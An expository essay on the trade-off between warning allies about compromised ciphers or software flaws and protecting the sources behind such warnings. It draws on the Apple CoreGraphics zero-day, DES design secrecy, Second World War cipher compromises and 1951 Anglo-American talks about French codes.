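# Sharing vulnerability findings with allies and rivals while protecting their sources

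## What a warning about a weakness can reveal

Governments, companies and independent researchers often find weaknesses in ciphers and computer systems that other people depend on. Each finder has to decide whom to warn and how much to tell them. A warning lets the recipient repair the system or stop using it, but it may also show how the finder learned of the weakness. If the knowledge came from a spy or intercepted messages, the people being watched can then cut off that access. Allies faced this problem in the Second World War, when they had to tell one another that the enemy was reading their codes, and sometimes their evidence came from enemy codes they had broken. Intelligence agencies face it today when they learn of a flaw in a phone that their own citizens carry.

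### A flaw in a phone and a flaw in a cipher

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could use to make a system do what its owner does not want. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the vulnerability. For example, Apple's security bulletin of September 28, 2026 covered a vulnerability in CoreGraphics, the component that draws images on iPhones, iPads and Macs. According to Digital Trends' *Apple patched an iPhone flaw attackers may already have exploited*, a specially made file could cause the system to write data in the wrong part of memory, and an attacker could potentially use that error to run code on the device. The memory error is the vulnerability, and the file is the exploit. Until Apple learned of the error, it was a zero-day, meaning a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it.

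*Apple Patches CoreGraphics Zero Day Exploited in Attacks*, from Infosecurity Magazine, reports that Apple credited Meta's product security team with discovering the flaw. The finding is what that team knew: where the flaw is, how it works, and any evidence that someone was using it. Apple was the recipient, and the public heard of the flaw along with the fix. This is the usual order in coordinated disclosure, where the finder tells the maker privately and the public learns after a fix or an agreed period. Every finding also has a source, meaning the person, interception, intrusion or system it came from, and a method, the technique that produced it. A method can work again as long as it stays secret. Apple has not explained how Meta's team learned of the flaw.

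The Data Encryption Standard, or DES, is a cipher that an IBM team developed around 1974 and that became an American national standard in 1977. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the team, disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team had known from the start about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method for reading enciphered messages without the key, and had kept it secret. The analyst gets a machine that holds the key to encipher two messages that differ in a chosen way. DES mixes the key into both messages in the same way, so that step doesn't change the difference between them. The difference then passes through sixteen rounds of scrambling, and some patterns of change are more probable than others. When a pair comes out as a probable pattern predicts, the analyst can deduce bits of the key.

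IBM's designers chose the cipher's internal tables so that these probabilities would shrink quickly. The attack is impractical against the finished DES because it needs more than 10¹⁵ bytes of chosen text. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for both American signals intelligence (intercepting communications and other signals) and communications security (protecting the country's own), had advised the designers. They published the whole algorithm but, after talks with the agency, kept the reasons for its design secret because those reasons would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. Many outsiders suspected that the secrecy hid a deliberate trap door.

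### A system that could be broken and a system that someone is breaking

Apple said of the CoreGraphics flaw that "Processing a maliciously crafted file may lead to arbitrary code execution," which describes a vulnerability. It also said it knew of a report that the flaw "may have been exploited in an extremely sophisticated attack" on particular people, which describes a threat. A vulnerability can exist without a threat. In the same month, Apple fixed a flaw in the handling of iMessages, listed as CVE-2026-86869 in the public catalogue of software flaws, which researchers apparently reported before any attacker had found it.

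Boak (1981), in *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, a set of lectures for newcomers to the NSA, made the same distinction. He said that vulnerabilities were usually fairly easy to discover, but that threats, which he defined as "demonstrated hostile capabilities, intentions, and/or successes" against American communications, were harder to prove. This is because anyone with a copy of the product or the cipher machine can study it for weaknesses, while showing that an opponent is using one usually requires observing the opponent.

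Boak's example comes from the Vietnam War. Monitoring teams from all four American services listened to their own side's battlefield radio and repeatedly showed how easy it was to follow. The users argued that the enemy was not intercepting them, then that he could not understand American jargon, then that he could not react in time even if he did. Overcoming these objections took years. The evidence came from captured documents, interrogations, some American interception and finally the capture of a whole enemy listening unit, whose logs held transcripts of thousands of American voice transmissions. All of this evidence is intelligence, but some of it is much more sensitive to reveal. The enemy knows that he has lost a listening unit, so showing its logs gives away little, whereas showing intercepted messages could reveal which of his own radio links the Americans can read.

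The political scientist James Igoe Walsh said in the interview *Intelligence Sharing* (2018) that this kind of intelligence is secret in two ways, because the target is trying to hide the information and the collector is trying to hide how they got it.

### Why anyone shares

The simplest reason to disclose a flaw is that the finder often uses the affected product too. The CoreGraphics flaw affected every iPhone from the iPhone 11 onwards, along with many iPads and Macs. A government that knew of such a flaw and kept quiet would leave its own officials' phones vulnerable.

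A less obvious reason is that a government's secrets also pass through systems it doesn't control. Even within one military, a single weak link can expose an operation. By late 1966 only about half of the American reconnaissance drones sent over North Vietnam were coming back. Investigators traced the problem to one voice link between two bases in the south, on which staff discussed flight plans days ahead under a weak code. Boak reports that when secure cipher machines replaced the code, losses dropped dramatically from the next day. Suppliers can expose a government's secrets in the same way. *Some bits from the 1981 NSA COMSEC Guide* (Bartl, 2015) contains passages from Boak's lectures in which the NSA comes to accept that Soviet interception in Washington reached well past its military and diplomatic customers, to defence contractors and private citizens on ordinary telephones. Allies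 can too. If two governments plan an operation together and one of them has a weak cipher, an opponent can read the plans of both. The stronger partner then gains from repairing the weaker one's cipher, even if it cares only about its own secrets.

### Clues that lead back to the source

Both the recipient of a warning and a third party with a spy in the recipient's government may try to work out the warning's source. The recipient may wonder whether the discloser has been reading its messages. The third party can be a danger even when the recipient is not. Suppose country A reads country C's messages and learns that C has broken country B's cipher, so A warns B. If C has an agent in B's foreign ministry, C will learn of the warning and have good reason to change the ciphers that A was reading. If C changes them, A loses its source even though B did nothing wrong on purpose.

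The details in a warning are the plainest clue to where it came from. A sentence copied from a telegram proves that somebody outside had the telegram. Technical detail can also give away a method, which is why the reasons behind DES's design stayed secret. Even a repair can reveal secrets. Coppersmith notes that outsiders recovered several of the design rules by working backwards from the published cipher.

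The timing of a warning is a subtler clue, because the recipient can compare it with other events. Apple's September bulletin mentioned a report of attacks. Cybernews' *Apple patches zero-day exploit possibly used in “extremely sophisticated” attacks* connected that report with an announcement earlier that month by the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian civil society organisation, that at least 14 people in Serbia had been targets of the Pegasus spyware since the start of the year. Nothing in the bulletin confirms the connection, but a reader with better information than a news site, such as the spyware's operator, could check it.

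Sometimes only a few people could have been the source of a leak. Governments limit who sees sensitive material. The Federal Judicial Center's *Keeping Government Secrets* describes a class of American documents, derived from particularly sensitive sources, that only a restricted set of people may read. If four officials saw a memorandum and a foreign warning repeats its contents, the leak came from one of the four or from the channel between them. A public credit can narrow the possibilities in a similar way. Because Apple had thanked Meta, Cybernews recalled that WhatsApp, a Meta service, had uncovered a comparable flaw the year before during a spyware campaign. Digital Trends called any link to a Meta service speculation, which is right on the public evidence. But an attacker who had sent the file over WhatsApp could guess from the credit alone who had noticed.

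Readers also compare what the discloser does next with the reason it gave. In August 2015 the NSA announced that it was moving away from elliptic curve cryptography, a family of methods it had promoted for years. Threatpost reported that the agency's stated reason was progress in quantum computing, which would eventually break those methods. Yet the agency kept endorsing RSA, an older method with the same weakness, which led some observers to suspect a motive unrelated to quantum computers, according to CryptoID's *Quantum computing NSA advisory sparks concern of secret advance ushering in cryptoapocalypse*. In *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, Koblitz and Menezes (2015) weighed the competing theories prompted by the statement's wording and timing. The theories may all have been wrong, but the episode shows how much people will try to infer from a few sentences if they think the author knows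 more than they do.

A suspicious recipient can actively look for the source of a warning by planting a false detail in one channel and seeing whether it turns up in the next warning. In the drone case, the American investigators ran a similar test by altering some messages on the suspect link and watching the results.

A series of warnings can reveal something that no single warning does. Apple had used nearly the same words, an "extremely sophisticated attack" on specific targeted people, about another iPhone flaw in February 2025, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated' targeted attacks*, counted the September flaw as the second such zero-day of the year. A reader with several such notices can compare their dates, products and credits, and ask what kind of observation would have produced them all.

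### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much such clues can change a recipient's opinion. The recipient multiplies the initial probability of each explanation by the probability that it would have produced the evidence, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose a government receives a warning that its diplomatic cipher is unsafe. It considers three ways the discloser could know: the discloser reads its traffic, has an agent in its service, or has made a technical study of the cipher. The warning may contain details from actual messages or only general advice to change the cipher. The discloser might also have sent nothing, so the two probabilities in each row of the table need not add up to one.

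| How they know | Before the warning | Chance of a warning with message details | After that warning | Chance of a general warning | After that warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They read our traffic | 5% | 0.9 | 40% | 0.1 | 7% |
| They have an agent | 20% | 0.3 | 53% | 0.1 | 29% |
| Technical study | 75% | 0.01 | 7% | 0.06 | 64% |

For the detailed warning, the three products are 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.06 and 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0075. They sum to 0.1125, so the probability that someone is reading the traffic is 0.045 / 0.1125, or 40%. For the general warning, the products are 0.005, 0.02 and 0.045, which sum to 0.07, so the same probability is 0.005 / 0.07, or about 7%.

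The details raise the suspicion of interception eightfold, while the general warning barely changes it. The size of the change depends on the ratio between the chances in a column. A discloser that reads the traffic is 90 times as likely to give message details as one that has only studied the cipher. For the general warning, the ratio is less than 2. The detailed warning also makes an agent the leading explanation, at 53%, so a government that was actually careless with its radio might start by hunting for a nonexistent traitor.

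General warnings reveal more as they accumulate. If the discloser sends five, each independent and with the same chances, the probability that the source was a technical study falls from 75% to about 19%. But the probability of interception never passes 20%, however many arrive, because a general warning is just as likely to come from an agent's report as from intercepted traffic and so doesn't help the recipient distinguish between them. A discloser can therefore try to hide a particular source by sending only what another plausible source would also have produced. This is difficult in practice because the numbers in the table are the recipient's estimates, which the discloser has to guess.

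American planners in Vietnam faced a real case of this problem. They knew the enemy had advance knowledge of air raids, and Boak lists the explanations they considered: interception of American signals, agents watching the preparations, and analysts who had noticed the repetitive pattern of past operations. Investigators found that insecure communications were the main source in two-thirds of the cases they examined, although agents had been a natural first guess because they were everywhere.

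### Evidence that persuades and evidence that exposes

A general warning protects the source, but the recipient may well ignore it. Boak told his students that nothing gets a user's attention like documented proof that an opponent is reading his messages, but that the first thing to remember before showing him the proof is how fragile its source is. He thought an instruction to stop using the ordinary telephone would work for about two weeks, and he advised against risking a good source for so little.

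In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) found the same conflict in diplomacy. States often want to reveal what they know about another state's violations but hold back for fear of exposing sources and methods. The two political scientists discussed several cases in Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations*. In 2019 the US Defense Intelligence Agency accused Russia of secret nuclear tests without giving details, and Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the claim as groundless. The same month, the American military released a surveillance video to support its charge that Iran had attacked oil tankers, but even allies questioned what it showed. During the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, President Kennedy published the aerial photographs of Soviet missiles in full. The photographs were conclusive, but publishing them did considerable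 damage to American intelligence collection.

Persuading a recipient does conflict with protecting a source, but less than these cases suggest. Evidence is persuasive if it would be unlikely to exist unless the warning were true, and it exposes a source if it would be unlikely to exist unless the discloser had that source. A quotation from a secret telegram is both persuasive and revealing. A demonstration that recipients can repeat on their own equipment is persuasive but may reveal little about the source, since a technical study could have produced it. Finders can often demonstrate vulnerabilities, so warnings about them have an advantage over warnings about threats. But demonstrations did not satisfy the radio users in Vietnam, who wanted proof of enemy activity.

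Apple warns people targeted by spyware but declines to explain what triggers a warning, because attackers could use the explanation to avoid detection. It describes these alerts as high-confidence and has sent them to people in over 150 countries. According to Access Now's *Apple threat notifications and spyware*, the alerts do not indicate whether the attack succeeded or who was behind it. Recipients can, however, have their phones examined. Amnesty International's *What are the Apple threat notifications?* reports that in many cases these examinations confirmed an infection, in countries including India, Serbia, Jordan and Armenia. Recipients can thus find their own evidence for believing the warning while Apple keeps its evidence secret. This approach works only when an attack leaves traces on something the recipient holds, which recording radio messages and deciphering them elsewhere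 does not.

Proof of a weakness is also wasted on a recipient who has no remedy. Boak called it worse than useless to impress a user with a problem without having a realistic solution. Even after the capture of the listening unit, battlefield security hardly improved, because the available voice cipher, NESTOR, was unpopular. According to the passages that Bartl circulated, it often cut a radio's range by a tenth or more and made pilots wait up to three-fifths of a second before speaking. The DES team, by contrast, had a remedy it could share but couldn't disclose the reason for it.

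### What the discloser is protecting

The phrase "intelligence sources and methods" comes from the National Security Act of 1947, and the Supreme Court quoted it in *CIA v. Sims* (reproduced on FindLaw). Besides sources and methods, disclosers have at least two other things to lose. It helps to distinguish all four because a measure that protects one may not protect another.

Protecting a source is most urgent when the source is a person. The Cipher Brief's *Why Protecting Sources and Methods Really Matters* argues that exposing a human source endangers lives and makes others harder to recruit. A discloser can sometimes reveal one source to protect another. War on the Rocks' *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond* recounts that Kennedy's photographs in the Cuban missile crisis came from U-2 spy planes, and that the world learned only later that Washington and London had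 also been relying on Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer.

A method for finding weaknesses can be worth more than any single finding, since it may produce others. IBM's DES team kept one such method, differential cryptanalysis, to itself for 18 years. That kind of secrecy lasts only until someone else discovers the method independently. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir did so, and their publication prompted the IBM team to speak.

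The discloser may also be exploiting the flaw. An agency that breaks into foreign phones through a zero-day loses that access when it tells the maker, even if its report hides how it found the flaw. Some governments therefore weigh disclosure against use in a formal procedure called an equities review.

A warning can also show how capable the discloser is. Biham and Shamir write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that they asked Coppersmith whether theirs was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known, and he refused to answer. The method was already in print and there was no source to protect, so his answer could have revealed only whether IBM's designers had known of a stronger attack. Sanitising a report by removing names and quotations protects the source and perhaps the method, but it cannot hide that the discloser was able to find the flaw.

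### Where AI enters

If an AI system finds a vulnerability in ordinary software, the flaw is the same kind as the one in CoreGraphics, because it is in a program that the maker can correct. But the source of the finding is now a model. Its owner can run it again on other code, and other people may have an equivalent model.

A typical flaw in an AI model is a jailbreak, an input that makes the model produce what its safeguards should refuse. The maker may have no faulty line of code to correct, and anyone else who reads the input that proves the weakness can use it as an exploit.

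## Warning allies that their codes were being read, 1941 to 1943

During the Second World War, codebreakers sometimes read an enemy message and recognised information that an ally had sent in cipher a day or two before. Warning the ally risked their own access to enemy messages. British, American and German officials all had to decide what to tell an ally between 1941 and 1943, and enough of their telegrams and memoranda survive to show whether several of the warnings led the ally to fix its codes.

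Some of these ciphers used codebooks. A clerk replaced each word or phrase with a group of characters from a book, then disguised the groups using separate tables. An enemy who had stolen the book still had to remove the disguise, by lining up messages that used the same part of the tables. Other ciphers, such as Germany's Enigma and the Japanese diplomatic cipher that the Americans called Purple, used machines.

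### Churchill's letter to Roosevelt

Britain and the United States began trading secrets about enemy ciphers in 1941. NSA's *United States Cryptologic History* recounts that British officials at first refused to discuss Enigma with American visitors to Bletchley Park, their codebreaking centre. The Americans disclosed that they had solved Purple and gave the British a replica of the machine, which made the British more open.

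Britain and the United States found it harder to discuss each other's ciphers. The Churchill Archives Centre holds an unsigned carbon copy of a letter of 25 February 1942, in which Churchill told Roosevelt that the two countries discussed their naval ciphers frankly but Britain seemed to lack information about American diplomatic and military ones. He said he had ordered British intelligence to stop working on American ciphers once the two countries became allies. He asked the president to handle the matter personally and, ideally, to burn the letter.

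Churchill was admitting that Britain had worked on a friendly country's ciphers. He was also warning Roosevelt that German and Italian analysts could attempt the same work. He had no enemy source to protect, since the knowledge came from Britain's own work. But the story could have damaged the alliance if it spread, which probably explains why he wanted only Roosevelt to read the letter. Roosevelt had only Churchill's word that the work had stopped.

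Churchill's letter does not seem to have led to any repair. On 9 July 1942 Roosevelt recalled in a note that the prime minister had "some time ago" described the two navies' cipher experts as being in close touch. He may have meant the letter or a conversation. Major General George V. Strong, the head of army intelligence, answered that the navies were further ahead in exchanging material because they had needed to communicate for much longer. More than four months after Churchill wrote, American officers were still explaining the state of liaison, and in the meantime the Axis had been reading an American military code.

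### The American attaché in Cairo

Colonel Bonner Fellers, the US military attaché in Cairo from 1940 to 1942, had wide access to the British command and radioed what he learned to Washington. According to *The unscrupulous Italian official and the code of colonel Fellers* (2015), he reported on the morale and movement of British units, and often listed the number of working tanks and aircraft by type. Some of his messages revealed upcoming operations. He encoded his messages with Military Intelligence Code No. 11, a codebook with substitution tables.

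Italy had stolen the codebook from the American embassy. Station HYPO's *Italy Once Stole Secret American Intelligence Codes* (2026) describes agents entering at night, photographing every page and returning the book within two hours. General Cesare Amè, who ran Italian military intelligence, later recalled keeping the embassy key on his office wall. Station HYPO calls the system the Black Code, apparently another name for No. 11.

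According to HistoryNet, the Germans used the reports for six months and 11 days, until mid-1942. Field Marshal Rommel, their commander in North Africa, called them "the good source". HistoryNet rates them as faster and broader than Ultra, Britain's intelligence from decrypted enemy messages.

Ultra did, however, give the British a clue. New Lines Magazine's *The Espionage That Won and Almost Lost the War at El Alamein* reports that German messages cited a "particularly reliable source" who knew the plans of the British command in Cairo. Margaret Storey, a 24-year-old at Bletchley Park, had to find out how the source knew. The German phrase was good cover because a reader could just as easily have suspected a spy at headquarters. The facts credited to the source were harder to disguise, since an investigator could look into who had known them and how each of those people had passed them on.

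The Americans also received a warning from inside Italy. Harrison, an American diplomat, telegraphed that a member of Italian intelligence had told a friend in the Vatican that the Axis had deciphered a message to Washington from the American consul in Cairo. The message described the weakness of British equipment in Libya, and the Italian said it was one of the factors that had led Rommel to advance as far as he did. Harrison asked Washington to protect the source and suggested that, if the report was true, the department might want to forbid use of the code.

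This warning was useful because it described one message by its origin, destination and subject, so officials in Washington could look for that message in their own files. It may also have misled them. The contents fit Fellers's reports, but an official who took the word "consul" literally could have searched the consulate's traffic and suspected the wrong code.

Fellers may have given an earlier warning himself. *Middle East*, a page on a website devoted to him, claims that he objected to the code and that his superiors dismissed his concerns. The site has an obvious interest in his reputation. The CIA's *The Lost Keys to El Alamein* portrays him much less favorably, as an ambitious "General Garrulus" who sent one radiogram after another.

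The accounts also differ on how much damage the leak did. According to Station HYPO's headline, the theft nearly made Britain lose the war. The Italian informant, who was closer to the events, claimed only that one telegram had contributed to one advance.

### The convoy cipher

Britain and the United States shared Naval Cypher No. 3, a codebook system that carried most of the radio traffic about Atlantic convoys, including routes, changes of course and meeting points for ships that had fallen behind. The Naval Historical Society of Australia reports that the cipher was introduced in June 1941 and that the B-Dienst, the German navy's codebreaking service, read it throughout 1942, reaching 80 per cent of the messages by December. British precautions stopped the Germans from reading it in mid-December. By February 1943 the Germans could read it again, and they sometimes learned of a change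 of course ten or twenty hours before the convoy made it.

The American warnings came from the Atlantic Section, a group of US Navy codebreakers who read the Enigma messages between U-boat headquarters and its submarines. Two chapters of a wartime navy history, *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence* and *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5*, record the section's suspicions almost message by message.

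U-boat headquarters often told its boats to expect a convoy, but this was weak evidence that the cipher was compromised, because agents, aircraft or an earlier sighting could have supplied the information. But on the night of 18 February 1943, headquarters rearranged two lines of U-boats within eight minutes. Nineteen minutes later it formed a third group to the south-east, where it would block the southerly route on which the Allies had just sent convoy ON 166. That group found the convoy on the morning of the 20th. On 26 February the section wrote about these moves to the office of Admiral King, the commander-in-chief of the US Fleet, and the section's commanding officer warned the office in person that the cipher might be compromised.

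King's office did not stop the leak. In mid-March the Allies turned convoy HX 229 due east, and the next day U-boat headquarters sent a group of boats racing east too, although no boat had radioed a report that justified the move. The attack that followed was the U-boats' most successful on a convoy up to that point.

The section needed the Germans to repeat something that could have come from only one Allied dispatch. Such repetitions appeared only in twice-enciphered messages marked *Offizier*, which took the section longer to read. On 22 March it read one that gave three points on the route of another convoy, TO 2, and a speed of 13 knots. The section told King's office the same day that the route was accurate, but it did not have the dispatches and could compare the route only with the office's own estimates of the convoy's position. When it later gained access to the convoy files, it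 found an Allied dispatch with the same speed and nearly the same three points. British codebreakers traced the German message to two dispatches that the Americans had not seen in those files.

Three more *Offizier* messages provided proof in May. An escort had reported convoy HX 237 at 43°56′ north, 48°27′ west, at 2130 Greenwich time on 6 May, making 9.5 knots. U-boat headquarters told its boats that an expected convoy had been at 43°57′ north, 48°25′ west, at exactly that time, making 9.3 knots. The German position was the middle of a chart square, so the match could hardly have been closer. The section had to get access to the convoy files through the navy's submarine tracking room to find the escort's report.

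King's office accepted this evidence. The British had meanwhile reached the same conclusion, and they proposed changing the cipher's tables every week until a new codebook, Naval Cypher No. 5, could come into effect. But a growing number of U-boat messages showed signs that the cipher was still compromised. The two navies switched to No. 5 on 10 June, 15 weeks after the section's first memorandum but only about four weeks after it had proof.

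The section had little to hide from the recipients. King and the First Sea Lord, the head of the Royal Navy, discussed the problem in Ultra signals, so they could be given all the evidence. The Germans might have asked why the Allies had changed their cipher, but they would have learned little from the change because navies replace codebooks regularly.

Secrecy about the Allies' own messages caused much of the delay. The American section had to fight even for daily estimates of convoy positions, and it did not receive the important dispatches rerouting convoys. The British had recorded cases of compromise before May, some going back to 1942, but they had German evidence that the American section lacked. The two navies' communications also overlapped so much that nobody seemed to know how often a message had gone out, or in which ciphers. The navy history suggests that closer cooperation might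 have settled the question earlier.

It counts at least 39 presumed or confirmed compromises in U-boat traffic from January to June 1943, and concludes that German codebreaking undoubtedly increased shipping losses and helped to lengthen the war. It is less clear how much an earlier change of cipher would have saved. The U-boats received their best intelligence in May, when they were losing the battle.

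The American history contradicts the Naval Historical Society of Australia's view that British signals were secure from June 1943. In September the section again saw U-boats waiting where convoys would pass, and it warned King's office that the Germans might be reading No. 5. The British doubted this and replied that the Germans could be getting a general picture from low-grade sources. This was plausible, since most convoys were following standard routes and, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of the Atlantic*, a German station near Bruges broke simpler British codes. But on 19 October an *Offizier* message predicted which square of the chart convoy HX 261 would be in at noon the next day. The escort had sent a meeting point inside that square, for the same hour, in No. 5. The British then agreed with the section. A second case followed in November, and after that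 U-boat traffic showed no sign that the Germans were reading the shared cipher.

### Moscow and Chungking

Britain was more guarded with the Soviet Union. On 3 April 1941, before the two countries were allies, Churchill sent Stalin information from Enigma about German intentions against his country. He attributed it to "a trusted agent" to protect the real source (International Churchill Society, 2013). Bradley F. Smith's *Sharing Secrets with Stalin* (1996) traces the later exchange of intelligence, which grew large despite mutual distrust. Smith relied on Western archives because he could not get access to the Russian ones.

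Churchill's message was about German forces, so it is not evidence that anyone warned Moscow about Soviet ciphers. According to the American navy history, the German navy was reading some Soviet traffic, including aircraft reports, weather reports and low-grade naval messages. Britain may well have passed on findings of this kind, but a warning about ciphers would have been harder to disguise as an agent's report, because far fewer people know which ciphers their side is reading than can see troops moving.

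The surviving American papers on Chinese Nationalist codes date mostly from 1944. A report released by the NSA concluded that Japan had been reading Chinese messages from the Salween front, near the Burmese border, as they were sent in May, June and July. At least one Japanese divisional headquarters did some of the decoding itself. The Japanese learned the positions and movements of Chinese units, the movements of British units fighting beside them, and sometimes Chinese plans of attack. The matter was important enough to be included in the *MAGIC–Far East Summary* of 30 October 1944, a digest of decrypted messages.

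American plans could leak in this way too. Japanese staff messages from the following winter, also released by the NSA, quote reports by China's military attaché in Washington, including one that discussed a possible American landing in south-east China. In an NSA file of intercepts from 1942 and 1943, one Japanese officer advised working on the easy codes of Turkey and other small countries to learn about the Allies, because British and American diplomatic codes were difficult.

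The Americans had to work out whose code had been broken before they could warn anyone. In September 1944 Lieutenant Colonel Kullback of the Signal Corps circulated a translated message that seemed to contain results of Japanese codebreaking in India. His colleagues replied that it matched no US Army system they knew, and that the code might be Chinese, British or locally produced.

Warning Chiang Kai-shek's government also carried a particular risk, because a recipient with its own codebreakers was better placed to work out how the discloser knew. South China Morning Post's *Belated spotlight on unsung hero who cracked Japan's wartime codes* reports that Chiang's codebreaking office, set up in April 1940 to read Japanese traffic, later extended its work to the British, American and Soviet missions in China. In *Chinese Codebreakers, 1927–45*, Yu blames many of the disasters of the war in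 Asia on failures to coordinate between services and between allies. The American papers establish that Japan was reading Chinese codes, but this does not settle whether Washington told the Chinese, or in what terms.

### Germany's warning to Japan

On 3 May 1941 Hiroshi Oshima, the Japanese ambassador in Berlin, telegraphed Tokyo that a German official had called on him in strict secrecy. The official said that a "fairly reliable" German intelligence organisation abroad had established that the US government was reading Ambassador Nomura's messages in Washington, and he asked for drastic steps. The warning was correct, since American codebreakers had solved Purple, Japan's diplomatic cipher, in 1940.

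Oshima thought at least two circumstances supported the warning. One survives in the part of his telegram that the Americans recovered. He believed that Germany itself was reading Japanese messages, and he remembered from an earlier posting that it had a large codebreaking organisation. He apparently reasoned that if the Germans could read Japanese messages, so could the Americans. Whether he was right about the Germans is disputed. German cryptanalysts told American interrogators that they had tried and failed to solve Purple, but in 1996 a man wrote to the historian Jürgen Rohwer claiming that they had succeeded.

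Tokyo passed the warning to Nomura, its ambassador in Washington, on 5 May in a telegram the NSA has since released, and asked whether he suspected anything. Nomura answered the same day that everyone who held codes and ciphers took the strictest precautions, and asked for specific examples or details. Tokyo had already asked Berlin for the source of the claim, but on 7 May the foreign minister, Matsuoka, told Nomura that the Germans refused to reveal it.

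All three telegrams between Tokyo and Washington went out in Purple, which the Americans could read, so they followed Japan's whole inquiry into whether its codes were being read. The US Navy translated Nomura's answer by 6 May and Matsuoka's reply on 7 May, the day it was sent. Only two copies of the second translation went out, to an admiral and a general.

On 20 May Nomura reported that he had discovered the United States was reading some of Japan's codes, though he did not know which ones. He said he would use a courier or some other safe means to explain how he knew. The inquiry thus confirmed the German warning in general terms but gave Tokyo no reason to single out Purple.

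Tokyo tightened its security. An official American history of the intercepts, reproduced in *Chinese Ambassador to Germany* (2009), records that Matsuoka asked his representative in Singapore to find out whether any foreigner could inspect a secret code being sent there. The ministry also told its diplomats to avoid sending a message in code when an enemy already knew its contents. This was sensible, since a codebreaker who has both the plain and coded versions of a message can work out part of the code. But most of the effort went into guarding books and papers, which could not protect the messages once American analysts had worked out the cipher machine.

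In these telegrams, Tokyo never gave a reason for keeping Purple. One likely reason is that Nomura's finding was consistent with the Americans reading only Japan's weaker codes. Another is that the ministry may have lacked people who could test the machine properly. Kazuji Kameyama, a former head of its telegram division, wrote in December 1945 that Japan's theoretical and technical knowledge of encryption had been badly underdeveloped during the war. According to The Japan Times' *Wartime diplomat deplored Japan's backward encryption tech* (2013), he wanted a research centre to build prototype cipher machines and train technicians. He was writing after the defeat, when the failure was obvious.

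In 1931 Herbert Yardley, who had run an American codebreaking office, published a book describing how it had read Japanese diplomatic messages, and Japan responded by replacing its ciphers. The book was a former insider's account of how the work was done, which was better evidence than Nomura had in 1941, a secondhand assurance from people who would not explain it.

### What made a warning succeed

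| Warning | How the discloser knew | What the recipient could check | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany to Japan, May 1941 | An intelligence organisation abroad, by its own account | Nothing specific | Japan kept Purple |
| Churchill to Roosevelt, February 1942 | Britain's own work on American ciphers | Nothing beyond Churchill's word | No repair that can be traced to it |
| Italian informant on the Cairo code | Work in Italian intelligence | One telegram, by origin and subject | Axis access ended in mid-1942 |
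| Atlantic Section on No. 3, February 1943 | U-boat movements in Enigma traffic | Suspicious timing | No change of cipher |
| Atlantic Section on No. 3, May 1943 | *Offizier* messages in Enigma traffic | A position, time and speed | A new codebook in about four weeks |

The two warnings about No. 3 make the most useful comparison because the discloser, recipient and cipher were the same. The main difference was that in May the recipient could compare a German message with one of its own dispatches. The comparison isn't perfect, because the replacement codebook was presumably closer to completion in May than in February, and the British were also pressing for action by then. But the dispute over No. 5 followed the same pattern, with the British doubting the section's inferences in September and accepting a matching message in October.

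Nomura had also asked Tokyo for concrete instances. Germany could perhaps have named one Japanese telegram that the Americans had read, which would have been much more convincing but might have helped Tokyo identify the German informant. Persuading an ally while protecting sources was much easier for the two navies, which shared a cipher and both already knew that Enigma had been broken. Each also stood to lose ships if the other's staff ignored the warning.

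The choice of channel also mattered. Tokyo used the link in question to discuss the warning, so the Americans would have been alerted to any change. Churchill put his warning in a letter and asked Roosevelt to burn it.

Even a successful warning protected Allied messages for only a limited time. According to the American navy history, the Germans needed five to seven months to make good progress against a new codebook, and there was no sign that they had ever broken the Allies' best cipher machines. The Allies had replaced one overused codebook with another, No. 5, and the first confirmed compromise of No. 5 came after little more than four months.

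## The British and American approach to France over its ciphers, 1950 to 1954

From 1 to 14 May 1951, British and American officials met in Washington to discuss whether to tell France that its ciphers were unsafe. France belonged to NATO, and both governments feared that the Soviet Union was learning Western plans from French diplomatic telegrams. Unlike the two navies that compared evidence from Enigma in 1943, the French were not part of the Anglo-American codebreaking partnership, and neither government wanted to tell them much about it. The two ambassadors in Paris did not raise the matter until nearly three years later, and by then the plan had changed from a shocking disclosure to a hint. The NSA has released many of the papers, with long passages blacked out.

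The report of the U.K.-U.S. Conference (1951) began with three ways of obtaining another government's communications. Method 1 was to get hold of the messages themselves, or their substance. Method 2 was to get the keys and codebooks, so that anyone who intercepted the messages could read them directly. Method 3 was interception followed by cryptanalysis. The delegates believed the Soviet Union could use all three against France. Britain and the United States knew how to stop Method 3 by supplying better ciphers. Stopping the other two depended on locks, guards and the loyalty of French staff.

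### Why better ciphers might not help

The delegates had a low opinion of French security. They thought that communists had seriously penetrated the posts and telegraphs administration and might make up 15 to 20 per cent of the ranks in the army and air force. They called the air ministry a particularly bad offender. They knew much less about the foreign ministry, the subject of the conference. They had little verifiable evidence of insecurity there and no information about how the French cipher services screened their staff. They also had no direct evidence that anyone in the French government had passed secrets to Moscow in volume, but they decided to assume that someone had.

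Better ciphers would therefore achieve little if the French government leaked. A Soviet agent with access to the keys could make a new cipher as useless as the old one, and an agent with access to the telegrams wouldn't need the keys. In its *Staff Study on the Improvement of French Communications* (1951), the Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA), the NSA's predecessor, had already insisted on reasonable assurance, before any negotiation, that poor physical security and unreliable staff would not cancel the gains.

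The conference still expected large benefits from success. Moscow would lose its fastest, most reliable and possibly most productive source on French foreign policy, along with a good source on Western policy wherever France took part. The delegates thought Soviet agents would also become less useful, because getting the best out of other intelligence work largely depended on a steady supply of intercepted messages. British and American officials could speak more freely to the French, and reforming the ministry's ciphers might encourage reform elsewhere in the government.

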